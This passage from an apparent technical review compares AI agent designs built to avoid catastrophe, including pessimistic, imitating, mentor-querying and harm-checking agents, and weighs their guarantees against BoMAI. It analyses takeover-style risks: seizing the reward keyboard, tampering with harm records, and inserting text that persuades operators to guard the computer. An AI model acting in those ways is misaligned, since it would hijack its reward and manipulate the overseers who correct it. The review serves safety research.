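These bounds are useful only if α or u is small compared with a prior weight that nobody knows. If the doomsday model has a prior weight of 2^-1000, a 1 percent bound requires u to be about 10^-303. The pessimistic agent would have to consider models that cover all but that share of its beliefs, including any that predict that harmless actions will cause disaster.

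Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which could in practice greatly raise the true model's weight. That would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit of description, and specifying E takes 100 bits, the doomsday model always has 2^-100 times the true model's weight. Even if the true model held nearly all the weight after the mentor's turn, u would have to be about 10^-32. Catastrophes that are harder to describe would require even more pessimism.

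This also weakens the case that the agent would be useful. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real, so a 99 percent pessimistic agent should outperform them. An agent with a u of 10^-32 could count on exploiting a pattern only if it was almost certain the pattern was real.

They do prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor from any position it reaches, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero, but they give no rate for either result. They also give a simple example in which the agent does better than the mentor. The mentor picks heads or tails with a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

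Bengio and colleagues used a small simulation to measure how caution affects an agent's reward and safety. The agent had up to 25 chances to choose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the game "exploded" if a reward exceeded a threshold. With a very small α, the harm check blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the check blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler check that averaged the theories' harm probabilities. They list preventing excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor's demonstrations might help.

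The imitator pays for its caution by asking more often. If θ_i is its probability of asking at step i, Cohen and colleagues prove that:

expected value of Σ θ_i³ ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

A is again the number of possible actions, and w is the prior weight of the demonstrator's real policy. Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking goes to zero.

They tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where it recommended types of restaurant to three demanding clients. It considered 531,441 possible policies and used an α of 10^-14, so the chance that the real policy ever left the set was at most about 5 in a billion. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 questions per run, or for roughly 4 percent of the clients' requests. No client quit. The theorem's upper limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50 questions, so the actual number can be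 far lower than the proof allows. But every simulated demonstrator exactly followed one of the policies the imitator considered, which no real person would do.

The bound on rare events is also very loose. Suppose an event would have probability p over t steps if the demonstrator always acted. As long as the real policy stays in the set, and if p is extremely small, the event's probability under the imitator is at most roughly:

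t² · s / [ln(1/p)]³

Here s is the right-hand side of the previous bound. With two actions, a w of 0.01, an α of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this limit is below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10^-7,000,000. A run this short has a better limit, because θ is never more than 1. Each step can therefore at most double the probability of a sequence of events, and 1,000 steps can multiply it by at most 2^1000, or about 10^301. Both limits are useless for an event that a demonstrator would cause once in a billion runs, because they are above 1. The imitator's guarantee is strong mainly for events that the demonstrator would never cause.

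If the number of hypotheses Kosoy's agent considers doubles, the horizon has to be about 64 times as long to keep the regret bound the same. The agent considers only a finite number of hypotheses, and each describes a world with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Making the horizon 10,000 times as long increases the number of times the advisor has to act by a factor of only about 10. But designers have to choose the horizon in advance, because the agent's settings depend on it.

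### Asking about unfamiliar situations

The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior weights or posterior beliefs. It asks the mentor for help when the current situation is too unlike the ones it has asked about before. It learns only from seeing what the mentor does and never observes how safe its actions were.

This requires an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. The difference in the probability of avoiding catastrophe is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

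They first prove that this assumption is not enough. In the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough, even when the mentor never would.

For example, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, which falls into one of 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and nothing about the other sections reveals which. If L is 1, the wrong action causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 times on average. An agent that asks 100 questions learns the safe action in at most 100 sections and has to guess in the rest. In a million steps, it will choose the wrong action about half a million times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

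The result improves if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent uses a standard learning method to predict the mentor's action, and sometimes asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions. It takes a predicted action only if the mentor chose that action in a similar enough past situation when the agent asked. Otherwise, it asks again. The learning method keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Over a run of T steps, both the agent's total extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero as T grows.

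Plaut and colleagues later extended this to agents that also have to earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. They compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a trap in the first step counts against the agent. They know of only two earlier reward guarantees for agents with outside help that count such a trap in full, one of which is Kosoy's. Cohen and Hutter's reward theorem compares the pessimistic agent with the mentor only from the position the agent has already reached, so it has the same gap as BoMAI's.

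Their bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table omits all other factors in the bound.

| Numbers per situation (n) | Share of steps with a question when T is 100 million | T at which the share is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 10^8 |
| 10 | 43 percent | 10^44 |
| 100 | 91 percent | 10^404 |

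The bound on the extra chance of catastrophe shrinks equally slowly, apart from a logarithmic factor. Describing a text conversation would probably take far more than ten numbers, so these bounds guarantee little for an agent like BoMAI. Plaut and colleagues say that an initial set of recorded examples could improve the bounds.

The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. In one of their examples, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar cancer risks. But if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a useful measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart. Research proposals would pose the same difficulty, because changing one ingredient can make a safe experiment dangerous.

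### How the designs compare with BoMAI

| Design | When the guarantee starts | Does it depend on the truth's prior weight? | How often a person has to help | Can the agent exceed that person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | After the unknown episode i₀ | Yes | The mentor's share of episodes goes to zero, but an operator scores every episode | Yes |
| Pessimistic agent | First step | Yes | Share goes to zero at an unknown rate | Yes, but perhaps not by much |
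| Kosoy's agent | First step, for a horizon chosen in advance | Yes, through the number of hypotheses | A small share of steps if the horizon is long and the hypotheses are few | Yes |
| Imitator | First step | Yes | Share goes to zero, with a very loose bound | No, it aims to match the demonstrator |
| Agent that asks about unfamiliar situations | First step, for a run of chosen length | No, it has no prior | Share goes to zero, very slowly if situations are complex | Not by design |
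| Harm check | First step | Yes | No mentor, but it needs information about what counts as harm | Depends on the agent and on how much the check blocks |

If the prior gives the truth little weight, BoMAI may act on wrong models for longer. The pessimistic agent, the imitator and the harm check would instead need larger sets, which make them ask more often, block more actions or attempt less. For anyone worried about early harm, that is a better way to fail, because people can see that an agent asks too many questions and decide not to use it.

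However, designers get this advantage only if they make the set large enough. Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance on estimating the weight of the demonstrator's real policy, and designers need that estimate to choose α. If α is too large, the imitator may look competent and ask few questions even though its guarantee does not hold.

### Whether any of these agents is unambitious

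These guarantees limit harmful events, lost reward or departures from what a person would do, but none of them makes an agent unambitious in BoMAI's sense of having no incentive to influence the outside world.

The pessimistic agent comes closest. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the same probability as in their main guarantee, causing an unprecedented event has no value to the agent as a means to reward. If nobody has ever seized the keyboard, seizing it would not look useful to the agent. But the result doesn't cover events that have already happened. If one of the mentor's texts once led an operator to buy a computer, the agent could have a reason to get an operator to buy another. Buying a thousand would be a different event, and the guarantee would cover it only if the corresponding doomsday model had enough weight.

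Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about reward hijacking, though they do not claim that it settles the matter. Suppose the agent's set contains one model in which reward is the number someone enters at a keyboard and another in which it is how satisfied the operators are. Taking over the keyboard would score well under the first model and badly under the second, so the pessimistic agent would give it a low rating.

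Bengio and colleagues apply a similar idea to records of harm. A theory in which harm means what actually happens and one in which it means what the records show make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. Evidence can't separate them, so the harm check keeps both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the true theory, the check could block the first attempt at it. Unlike BoMAI's memory penalty, this check doesn't require the intended theory to be the simpler one, but the true theory needs enough prior weight to stay in the set of theories the check uses.

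Kosoy's agent could still have ambitious goals, but it can act on them only in ways the advisor might. If seizing control of the reward were the best long-run policy, an advisor who would never do so would violate her assumption that the advisor sometimes takes a best action, and her regret bound would no longer apply. The agent would still avoid seizing control as long as it had not discarded the true hypothesis. An imitator would be about as ambitious as the person it imitates.

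Designers could try to combine the approaches by putting a pessimistic agent in BoMAI's sealed room and having it consider only the current episode's rewards. But BoMAI's memory penalty protects people by giving the memory-cell model a very low weight, and the pessimistic agent's guarantee requires it to consider models with very low weights. The memory-cell model could therefore return to the set of models the agent considers.

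Suppose the operator would enter 0.9 for a good answer, and the memory-cell model predicts a 5 percent chance that someone will later erase the stored reward. The answer's rating is then that model's expected reward, 0.855. If the agent could add a passage that convinced the operator to guard the computer after leaving the room, the rating would rise to 0.9. The agent would therefore have a reason to influence the outside world, although it would have no reason to hijack its reward, because the intended model would still predict 0.9. It would leave the passage out only if another model in the set, such as a doomsday model, predicted that guarding the computer would lead to a lower reward.
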